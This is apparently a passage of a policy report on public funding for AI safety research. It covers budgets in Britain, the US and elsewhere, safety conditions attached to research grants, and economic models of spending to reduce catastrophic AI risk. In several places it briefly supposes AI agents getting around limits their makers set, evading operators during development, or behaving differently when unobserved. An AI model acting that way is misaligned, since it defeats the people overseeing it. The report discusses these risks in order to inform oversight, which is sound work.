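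ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aimed to provide mathematical assurance about what an AI system would do in a particular setting. If the AI balances supply and demand on a power grid, for example, engineers first write a formal model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the plan will never cause those events in the model, and a separate program checks the proof. Operators need to trust only the model, the statement and the checker, which are easier to inspect than the AI. The hard part is writing a model accurate enough that what is proved about it also holds for the real grid.

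General AI research in the UK gets much more money than safety research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years from 2026.

In October 2026 ministers added a package of about £600 million. The breakdown below, from Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), adds up to £621 million.

| Purpose | £ million |
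| --- | --- |
| Biosecurity: an AI laboratory to detect threats, and countermeasures | 165 |
| Cyber defence for infrastructure and the wider economy | 130 |
| Extra money for AISI | 120 |
| Investment in companies working on robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | 60 |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| AI work by regional mayors | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 |
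| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | 15 |

OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of free use of their models.

Nearly half of the package, £295 million, is for defences against pathogens and cyberattacks. These would help whether or not AI was the cause, and even if models can't be made to refuse harmful requests. A third goes to industry, skills, general research and other purposes that have little to do with catastrophe. Money for research on loss of control has to come mostly from AISI's £120 million, which also pays for work on misuse. This split suggests that ministers take all these dangers seriously but are more willing to spend on defending against pathogens and cyberattacks, for which the remedies are familiar.

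### Europe, Canada and China

Official figures elsewhere are less complete. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. In 2025 its AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help in evaluating risks from the most capable models, with separate lots for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a misleading estimate of safety's share, because the tender runs for several years and supports enforcement of the AI Act, and the research programmes include an unknown amount of work on trustworthy AI.

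Canada's 2024 budget announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million (2.1%) over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. Another C$2 billion was for computing power, which is expensive and which safety researchers can also use.

China publishes no total for its spending on AI safety research. It announces large investment funds, such as one of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025, but these buy stakes in companies and are a poor guide to research spending. China's statements on loss of control over AI are among the most explicit of any government, but no published figure shows how much funding has resulted from them.

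### Two ratios, step by step

The federal computing office's estimate of $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 can be a starting point for calculating what share of US public AI funding goes to safety research.

1. For a low version, count only CAISI as safety. Its ceiling for fiscal 2026 was $10 million. Dividing by $3.3 billion gives 0.3%.
2. For a high version, take the top of the Federation's range, 15%, and apply it to NSF's $800 million. This gives $120 million.
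3. Add the whole of NIST's AI money for fiscal 2026, $55 million, to get $175 million. Dividing by $3.3 billion gives 5.3%.

The figures come from different years. The 15% is from 2018–2022, the NSF total is from about 2023, the NIST figure is from 2026 and the denominator is from 2025. The high version also includes privacy and fairness research, and all of NIST's AI work, whether or not it concerns safety. Counting only NSF's robustness and interpretability work plus CAISI lowers it to about 2%. Both versions leave out any safety research at the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, so 5.3% isn't a strict upper limit. If Congress grants CAISI's full request, the low version rises to 0.8%.

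The British ratio uses UKRI's plan of £1.6 billion over four years.

1. For a low version, count only dedicated research funds: £59 million for Safeguarded AI and £27 million for the Alignment Project, or £86 million.
2. Add this to UKRI's plan for a total of £1,686 million. The share is 5.1%.
3. For a high version, multiply AISI's £66 million by four, which gives £264 million. Add its extra £120 million and the £59 million for Safeguarded AI to get £443 million. (This leaves out the Alignment Project, because AISI pays for some of it and the money would count twice.)
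4. Add the £443 million to UKRI's plan for a total of £2,043 million. The share is 21.7%.

These numbers also mix periods. ARIA and AISI began their programmes before UKRI's plan began, and AISI may spend the £120 million over a different period. The low estimate counts private and foreign contributions to the Alignment Project as British public money. The high estimate counts all of AISI's work as research, although part of it is testing for ministers. Both estimates count none of UKRI's own £1.6 billion as safety funding, which is surely wrong and understates the shares. They also leave out defence and any computing outside the plan, which overstates them.

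| | Counted as safety | Share of AI research money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, low | CAISI only | 0.3% |
| US, high | 15% of NSF's AI money, plus all of NIST's | 5.3% |
| UK, low | Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project | 5.1% |
| UK, high | AISI and Safeguarded AI | 21.7% |

The British range starts about where the American range ends, but the two are percentages of different totals. The American total covers research by every civilian agency, while the British total is mainly one funder's plan, which makes the British share look larger. Counting only each country's testing institute gives a fairer comparison. The American share is then 0.3%, and the British share, using AISI's regular budget, is about 14%. No plausible correction to the totals would close that gap.

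### The call for one third

In the 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Even the higher estimate for Britain falls well short of that. In the United States, a third of $3.3 billion would be $1.1 billion a year, about forty times CAISI's requested budget.

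The researchers include ethics in their category, so a funder could meet part of the target with work on fairness. They chose one third to make safety funding comparable to capabilities funding, and did not derive it from an estimate of the risk or of what extra research would achieve. The figure is best read as a statement about priorities. A calculation of how much a government ought to spend could give a higher or lower figure.

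Publication counts are more encouraging than budgets. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers at three leading AI conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose even faster than their share, because the field as a whole was also growing.

A count of safety papers doesn't show clearly who paid for the research, because it combines work by companies, charities and governments. It also gives a student's side project the same weight as the result of a million-dollar grant. The safety share of papers could rise because public agencies changed their minds, because AI companies hired more safety researchers, or because capable models became cheap enough for any university group to study. The share at conferences would also rise if companies stopped publishing their best capability research but still published on safety, even if the amount of research on each stayed the same.

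### Is the money coming from companies instead?

A low public share does not necessarily mean that safety research is neglected. AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers and have strong reasons to fund some of this work, since customers do not want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data. Their budgets are also far larger. Reuters puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion. If, for illustration, the company spent 2% of that on safety research, the total would be $240 million, nearly nine times what the president requested for CAISI. A finance minister could reasonably ask what another $10 million of public money would add.

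Shares of spending can also mislead because safety research may be cheaper than capability research. Training a new frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a small team can look for flaws in an existing model. A country might have equal numbers of good researchers on both problems and still spend ten times as much on capabilities. Funding can also grow faster than the supply of qualified researchers. If only a few hundred people can do useful work on loss of control, doubling their grants in one year will mostly raise their salaries.

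These are good reasons not to judge a government by whether it meets one third, or any other share, but they are weaker reasons for complacency. Outsiders can't check how much companies spend on safety, and companies can change their minds. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it disbanded the team the following May. Companies also tend to study their own models and the problems that affect their products, and they have less reason to pay for results that would delay a release.

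The argument from private funding is weakest for independent testing. A company can test whether its own model helps with biological weapons, but it can't judge the result neutrally, and it may lack the classified knowledge needed to tell whether the model's answers would really help. CAISI and AISI exist largely to provide independent testing. If CAISI has too few staff to test every important model before its release, more spending by Anthropic or OpenAI on their own research won't provide the missing tests. Obernolte and Babin both seem to have accepted that $20 million a year would be too little for CAISI's duties, and neither could say how much would be enough.

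## What safety conditions come with public money for AI research?

Funders can also affect safety through the conditions they attach to other research funding. Most conditions on public AI money protect personal data, domestic technology, and people who take part in experiments. British and European funders also ask about wider harm to society, and in 2022 Congress told NSF to start doing so. But none of the funders discussed here has a standard condition requiring researchers to test whether their AI would resist correction or help someone commit mass murder.

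Suppose a university team wants $1 million to build AI agents that design chemistry experiments, run them on laboratory robots and revise their plans for days without supervision. The agents might find new medicines, but someone could also use them to develop a nerve agent. Working unsupervised for days would also give the agents plenty of time to get around the limits their makers set. How much the team has to discuss these risks depends on the funder.

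### The path through the National Science Foundation

At NSF, a programme officer sends the proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten. NSF's standard questions for these reviewers cover the project's potential to "benefit society or advance desired societal outcomes", its originality, its plan, and the team's qualifications and resources, but none of them is about harm.

| Stage | What people check | Must anyone ask about large-scale harm? |
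| --- | --- | --- |
| Team applies | Benefits to society; extra instructions for research on people, animals and some dangerous biology | Only in the biology |
| Outside experts review | Scientific merit and benefits to society | No |
| Programme officer recommends, division director approves | The reviews and the programme's needs | No |
| Grants office reviews | Business, financial and policy matters | No |
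| Security staff review (quantum research first) | Foreign ties, missing disclosures, national security | Only as a national security matter |
| Senior appointee reviews | The president's priorities, the national interest, public safety | Not specifically |
| Team reports each year | Progress | No |

NSF's guide for applicants has a heading for biological research that others could misuse, but none for AI. Congress tried to fill this gap in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which gave NSF until August 2024 to require applicants to discuss ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe how their work could "intentionally or unintentionally cause significant societal harm", which is broad enough to cover both misuse and loss of control. However, Congress had in mind risks that are "readily foreseeable or quantifiable", and applicants may instead state that they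 see none. NSF's director decides how much the answers count.

It isn't clear that NSF has carried this out. NSF's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which asked the public for advice, came out 18 days after the deadline. The main guide dates from before the deadline, and NSF has since amended it through supplements. In 2026 the agency drafted a replacement. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, lists changes to research security, training and the power to end grants, but no question about societal harm. (The draft contains more changes than Cobb covers.)

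Even a compulsory question about harm might not carry much weight. In a staff survey in the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), 61% gave more weight to scientific merit than to a project's effects on society, and only a little over half thought it was clear how to assess those effects. The board, which sets NSF's review policy, wants to rename the second criterion "Societal Benefits", and a question about harm would fit awkwardly under that title.

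NSF's security check comes after scientific review. Under *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024), staff look for foreign appointments and funding, information the applicants failed to disclose, and possible national security concerns. NSF started with quantum research and planned to add AI later, according to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024). The checks mostly concern who might obtain the research. A team with no foreign ties could pass easily even if its AI agents were dangerous, unless someone at NSF treated the danger as a national security matter.

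The newest check is political review, which Trump ordered in August 2025. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (White House, 2025) requires agencies to have senior appointees review grants before issuing them. Appointees may not fund initiatives that "compromise public safety", and agencies must take steps to write terms that let them end grants at will. An official worried about the chemistry agents could use these powers to stop the project. But Trump gave appointees no test for deciding which AI research is dangerous. In the order's preamble, he calls an unsafe laboratory in Wuhan the likely source of COVID-19, but his only complaint about AI is that NSF paid for tools to censor social media. Neely (2026) reported that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked NSF to keep peer review as the main basis for awards and to narrow the leadership's role.

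### What British and European funders ask

UKRI's standard application form has a section on ethics and responsible research and innovation (RRI), which includes the question "What are the ethical or RRI implications and issues relating to the proposed work?" Applicants who see no issues must explain why. The chemistry team could hardly answer the question without mentioning chemical weapons, but it could easily leave out loss of control, and reviewers might not notice.

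After an award, UKRI relies heavily on universities to uphold ethical standards. The Economic and Social Research Council, its social science branch, funds only organisations that have procedures for doing so. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, the council considers suspending payments or ending a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the project no longer merits support. These committees mostly protect the people researchers study. The chemistry team does not study people, so an ethics committee might never review its project.

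Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has the most elaborate procedure. Applicants must state on a checklist whether the project involves "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". If it does, they must say whether this raises concerns about human rights and values, and how they will deal with them. A separate security checklist covers "potential for misuse of results", including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The chemistry team would have to answer yes on both.

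The previous programme, Horizon 2020, already worked this way. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, two or more independent experts screened proposals shortlisted for funding, sometimes after an initial check by staff. Serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment. Experts can set requirements that become part of the grant contract, and the European Commission can reject or end a project on ethical grounds.

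EU law also bars Horizon money from a few kinds of research, such as human reproductive cloning, but not from any kind of AI research. The closest thing to a condition on AI behaviour was in the proposal template from the programme's early years, which required applicants to show that their AI would be reliable and would minimise unexpected harm. This was a sensible engineering requirement, but it didn't oblige applicants to consider whether a system might work reliably towards the wrong goal.

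### Why the EU AI Act leaves most research alone

The AI Act exempts most research, so it does not fill these gaps. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

The exemptions end at different points. If the chemistry agents are only ever used as a scientific instrument, Article 2(6) can exempt them indefinitely, even if scientists use them every day. If the team plans to sell them, only Article 2(8) applies, and that exemption ends once the team puts the agents on the market or supplies them to a first user. It never covers tests in real-world conditions, and researchers must still obey other EU laws. A team that uses a commercial chatbot in its research can't rely on Article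 2(6), because the chatbot wasn't developed solely for science.

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such exemptions. Member states and the European Parliament added them during negotiations, and explained in the preamble that the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects. There is also a practical case for the exemptions, since without them a doctoral student building a prototype that never left the laboratory might have had to meet the rules for a finished product.

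This approach suits harms that reach people through products. It is less suited to catastrophic risk, because a thief could steal a model before its release, or the model could evade its operators during development. Legislators partly addressed this for the largest models. A company preparing one for the market must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass the 10^25 threshold, and the company may learn this before training ends. Few academic projects approach that threshold.

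### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

The chemistry team might also apply to the Genesis Mission, which has similar aims. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump told the Department of Energy to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department also had to review which federal laboratories have robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation".

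Most of the order's safeguards protect data and computers. The department must follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must comply with privacy and export-control requirements, and the department must apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users. These safeguards offer some protection against catastrophe because they make it harder for a hostile state to steal a model or for a terrorist to use the chemistry agents. LawAI, a legal research institute, infers that the administration expects the mission to support research with "complex security and safety considerations", but notes that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations.

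Nothing in the order deals with how the AI behaves. The department doesn't have to check that an agent follows its instructions, stays within its permissions or stops when told. Each year the energy secretary must report to the president on the platform's capabilities, its users, scientific results, partnerships and any further powers the mission needs. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The report doesn't have to cover accidents or unexpected behaviour by AI, though the secretary could include them. Officials could also set rules for halting an experiment run by AI through the review of robotic laboratories, which has to cover the technical and operational standards those laboratories need.

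Agreements between national laboratories and companies follow a similar pattern. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a company and a laboratory share staff, equipment and results. The standard terms deal with patents, confidential data, export controls, liability and manufacturing in the United States. The contractors who run the laboratories also have to identify hazards and set controls before work starts. The department designed that rule for dangers such as radiation, explosives and chemicals, and it would cover a robot that could start a fire. It would cover a model that behaves differently when unobserved only if the laboratory's safety staff regard that as a hazard.

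### Defence research and public computing

The Pentagon has firmer rules on AI behaviour than the civilian funders, but they apply mainly after the research stage. Its 2020 ethical principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, which is close to a condition against loss of control. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field.

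University research for DARPA usually takes place years before either approval. The 2023 directive also exempted cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles, so an AI hacking agent could avoid the review required for an armed drone. The main controls on early research concern secrecy. Since 1985, federal policy has been to leave the results of basic research unrestricted wherever possible and to classify them when national security requires it. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

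Applications for public computing time tend to get a narrower review than grants. Reviewers for the National AI Research Resource pilot considered whether a project fitted the pilot's themes, whether the team was ready and whether it had asked for suitable machines. Users then had to follow each provider's acceptable-use rules. The first call favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI, which directed some computing time to safety but did not impose a safety test on other projects.

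Computing centres are well placed to do more because they can measure how much processing a training run uses, whereas grant reviewers have to guess from a proposal how capable the finished system will be. The centres could require extra tests for training runs above a certain size. Most university projects would fall well below any sensible threshold and face no new paperwork.

### Stanford's experiment

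The best evidence on what a broader condition would do comes from a single university, Stanford. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), also published in *PNAS*, describes the first year of a review there. The university's HAI institute agreed not to release grant money until a panel had considered each project's risks to society. The money came from the institute, so the study tests the method but not a government's willingness to use it.

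The process had four steps:

1. Applicants wrote a statement, about a page long for small grants, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to explain what they would do about those risks.
2. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on merit, and sent only those to the panel.
3. At least two panelists from different fields read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5.
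4. The panel either passed the project with comments or asked the team to respond, sometimes more than once. It could recommend rejection, but the institute kept the final decision.

The panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after panelists asked whether the tutors might displace teachers. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published.

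Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. One such change was rethinking the project's main question to put privacy first.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the results are self-reported and that there is no record of how the researchers would have behaved without the review. A few researchers had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The people who designed the review also wrote the study, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. The study can't show whether any of the changes prevented harm.

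Stanford continued the review, and by November 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter to NSF from scholars involved in the review (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%, and errors by AI tools came up in 34%. The letter does not list loss of control among the common risks. Perhaps few of the projects posed that risk, or perhaps neither the form nor the panelists prompted anyone to consider it.

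### Burden and foresight

The Stanford scholars urged NSF to ask its reviewers about a project's potential "to harm society or advance harmful societal outcomes", and to add one or two panelists with relevant expertise. FASEB instead recommended that NSF use a separate process, noting that agencies choose merit reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, which may not help them judge social or security risks.

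Either way, someone has to read the proposals, and NSF was already short of time. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left a large backlog, and NSF gave its staff more flexibility in merit review to help them catch up. But the extra work would be modest if panels saw only the AI projects that NSF already wanted to fund. The Federation of American Scientists counted roughly 1,000 possible AI grants a year. If two panelists read each one, they would add 2,000 reviews. That is less than 2% of the roughly 114,000 reviews that NSF's 38,000 or so yearly proposals already require at three reviewers each. Bernstein and colleagues also think that a first look by staff could roughly halve the number of proposals that reach a faculty panel.

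A statement of possible harms may be more work for applicants than for reviewers. One Stanford engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad ways to use their technology. That is trivial for a $60 million project but a nuisance for a small one, especially as NSF funds only about one proposal in five and most teams would do the work without getting a grant. NSF could avoid this by asking for the statement only after a proposal had passed scientific review, but researchers would then think about harm later, after settling much of the design.

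Predicting what a project will lead to is harder. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, mainly as a better way to translate text. An ethics panel reading their plan would probably have discussed translation errors, and its approval would not have been useful evidence about the systems that followed. Some of the Stanford researchers worried instead that panels would imagine harms too freely and block important questions.

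Researchers can sometimes foresee how their work might be misused. One Stanford team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use it to find poisons. The team promised to monitor the algorithm's use, but panelists pressed them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Scientists at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals demonstrated the danger in 2022, when they reported that a drug-discovery model they had set to seek toxicity generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

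Loss of control is harder to judge in advance because it depends on abilities that may emerge only during the research. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that funders and universities should also review projects afterwards. For AI, a check partway through would be even more useful. A funder could hold back half of the chemistry team's $1 million until outsiders had tested whether the agents stayed within their permissions and stopped on command.

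NSF has some of what it would need for this. It collects annual reports, and Congress has told it to encourage researchers to update their account of risks in them. Agencies' broader powers to end grants would also let it act on a failed test. But NSF would need someone to do the testing, and CAISI, with at most $10 million for 2026, could not test hundreds of university projects. NSF would also have to define failure before a project began. Otherwise researchers would have good reason to fear that officials were using safety as a pretext for cancelling work they disliked.

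## How much should a government spend, or slow down, to reduce a catastrophic risk?

US agencies already have a method for deciding how much to pay to prevent deaths. They estimate how many lives a measure would save on average, multiply that by a dollar value per life, and compare the result with the measure's cost. According to Robinson, a health policy researcher at Harvard, agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. That requirement does not cover research budgets, but the same calculation works for them.

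### A price on small risks

Economists call the sum per life the value of a statistical life. They infer it from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk, for example by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs, so it isn't a judgement of what any particular person is worth. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The figure published with the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is now $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023, so $13 million is slightly conservative.

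For a risk that would kill everyone in the United States, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The country has about 340 million people. Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) saves 34,000 lives on average.
2. At $13 million each, those lives are worth about $440 billion.
3. The president requested $27 million for CAISI. Dividing that by the value of all 340 million lives gives the cut in risk at which the programme breaks even: about 6 in a billion, or 0.0000006 percentage points.

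The programme therefore has to save about two American lives on average. If the risk of everyone dying because of AI is 1%, CAISI has to remove less than a millionth of it. If the risk is only one in a million, CAISI has to remove about 0.6% of it, which is harder but not absurd.

This calculation counts only Americans alive now and assumes that the benefit is immediate. If the cut in risk comes ten years after the spending, and officials discount future benefits at 7% a year, the $440 billion falls to about $225 billion and the break-even point roughly doubles.

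### Does the method hold for losses this large?

The total is very large, but each person's risk changes by only 1 in 10,000, about the size of change economists study. The method is unreliable for larger changes. At $13 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1.3 million to each American, about 15 times the country's annual output per person. Most people could not pay that much, and people will pay less for each further cut in risk as they have less money left for everything else.

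The method also treats 34,000 separate deaths as equal to a 1-in-10,000 chance that the whole country dies together. The economist Charles Jones notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that many people think the second is worse. Someone who accepts a risky job for higher pay expects family, friends and country to carry on afterwards, so the extra pay does not measure the value of avoiding the loss of them all. The standard figure therefore probably understates the value of preventing extinction, though nobody knows by how much.

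### A package worth $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the ordinary test to a specific list of measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They derive a risk of at least 17% over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%). If that risk is spread evenly over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

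Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and choose cautious values for almost everything else: $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, with all costs counted at the start and all benefits at the end. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. It rises to over 20 times the cost if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is more realistic, and the other inputs take more typical values.

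The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine many possible versions of the world in 2025 and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, but this restates the assumption without testing it.

Their package is also mostly for defences against pathogens, which account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise. At most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can justify the pandemic measures without estimating the chance of unprecedented events, because a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and the last one cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. AI has no comparable record, but on their cautious assumptions the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut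 the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

### A share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, deals with affordability by giving people a limited income. They divide it between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which comes due after about ten years. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

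Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. Jones first tries 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which gives spending of about 1.8% of income.

The fuller version starts by assuming a 1% risk, half of which spending could remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

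| Inputs | Best spending each year (% of GDP) | Risk left (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

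These percentages look too high even on Jones's own inputs. Ten years of spending at the baseline rate costs about $134,000 per American, given GDP of $85,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million per life. The equations in this March 2025 draft appear to include the cost of only one year of spending but the risk reduction from all ten. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, and the best budget for a 1% risk is zero.

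The answer changes quickly as the risk rises. If the risk is 5% and the other inputs are unchanged, the first dollar returns about two dollars and the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So the case for spending this much depends on whether those researchers are roughly right. If the risk is 1%, the case is weaker than Jones suggests.

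Small programmes need to be assessed separately. Jones assumes that spending about $29 trillion, a year of US GDP, would remove only half of the removable risk. At that rate, $27 million would cut the risk by about 3 in a billion, half of what CAISI needs to break even. But Jones's assumption is a guess about an effort that absorbs much of the economy. A sensible funder starts with the cheapest improvements, and the first few million dollars spent on tests that nobody else is running could easily reduce risk more per dollar than the trillionth dollar would.

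### How much danger is growth worth?

Governments can also reduce risk by slowing AI down, and the main cost is then the benefits that people lose or receive later. Jones studied this choice in the 2023 paper, with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, g / δ is 10 and it makes sense to go ahead. As people get richer they have more to lose, v rises, and at 10 they should stop. If the yearly risk is 2%, g / δ is only 5 and they should never start.

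How long they should run the AI depends on how much people value extra consumption once rich. Under logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), they should run it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a coefficient of 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, and they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. Economists regularly use both assumptions, so a government could justify very different policies by choosing between them.

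Jones's second model, which has a single risk at the start, gives the strongest argument for speed. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. If AI would also halve the death rate, they should accept up to 29%. Doubling people's wealth matters less the richer they already are, but a longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. Jones made up the risk and growth figures to show how the trade-off works. He also acknowledges that the model only allows a choice between using AI now and never using it, so delaying for safety research is not an option.

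### Waiting to learn

Delay is the subject of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to go back. A sector should switch when

G > μ × λ × η × L

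G is the extra output it gains now. On the other side, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, η is the chance that switching back is impossible (a different η from Jones's), and L is the total future loss from being stuck.

The longer a new technology goes without causing a disaster, the less likely it is to be disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start in the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

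They conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes L larger. The size of this effect depends heavily on their discount rate of 4%. Future damage counts for about 70 times its current yearly level when growth is 2.6%, but 500 times when growth is 3.8%, because growth then almost cancels the discounting. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

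In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this with taxes that vary by sector, or by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record. This suggests that public funders should pay for research on AI in general but hold back its use in areas such as power grids or weapons.

That approach suits misuse and accidents better than loss of control. In the model, society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors adopt the technology, and a sector that hasn't adopted it is safe. But a decade without disasters from weak AI systems might reveal little about strong ones, and a system that escapes from a laboratory could harm sectors that never used it. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that people might learn to use the technology safely through early use, which would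 favour trying it in a few places first.

### Who gives up the computing power?

Safety research on advanced AI needs processors that someone else would otherwise use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a single AI company overseen by a regulator. The company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

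Taking computing power from customers leaves the pace of AI unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of ability but also exposes people to each level for longer. Customers pay either way, since slower research means that better models reach them later. The regulator should take the next unit from capability research when

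R₁ / C₁ > R₂ / C₂

where R is the reduction in danger and C is the loss of services to customers, with 1 for capability research and 2 for customers.

In Gan's main case, taking a unit of computing power from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. Whether it is also the better choice depends on what happens to the research machines once the company reaches its goal. If customers can use all of them immediately, they benefit a lot from an early finish, so it is better to take computing power from customers now. If they can use none of them, delay does little harm, and the computing power should come from capability research. The two options are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of all computing power.

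If customers give up services worth about two months of the average during the 18 months, and most of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan assumes that safety research works well enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If it were less than about 16% as productive as that, slowing capability research would reduce the risk by less than taking the same computing power from customers.

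A public supercomputer serves scientists rather than customers. An agency that wants more computing time for safety research can take it from biologists and physicists or from people training more capable models, and Gan's comparison gives it a way to choose between them. The model accounts for competition between companies only by limiting delay to 12 months.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

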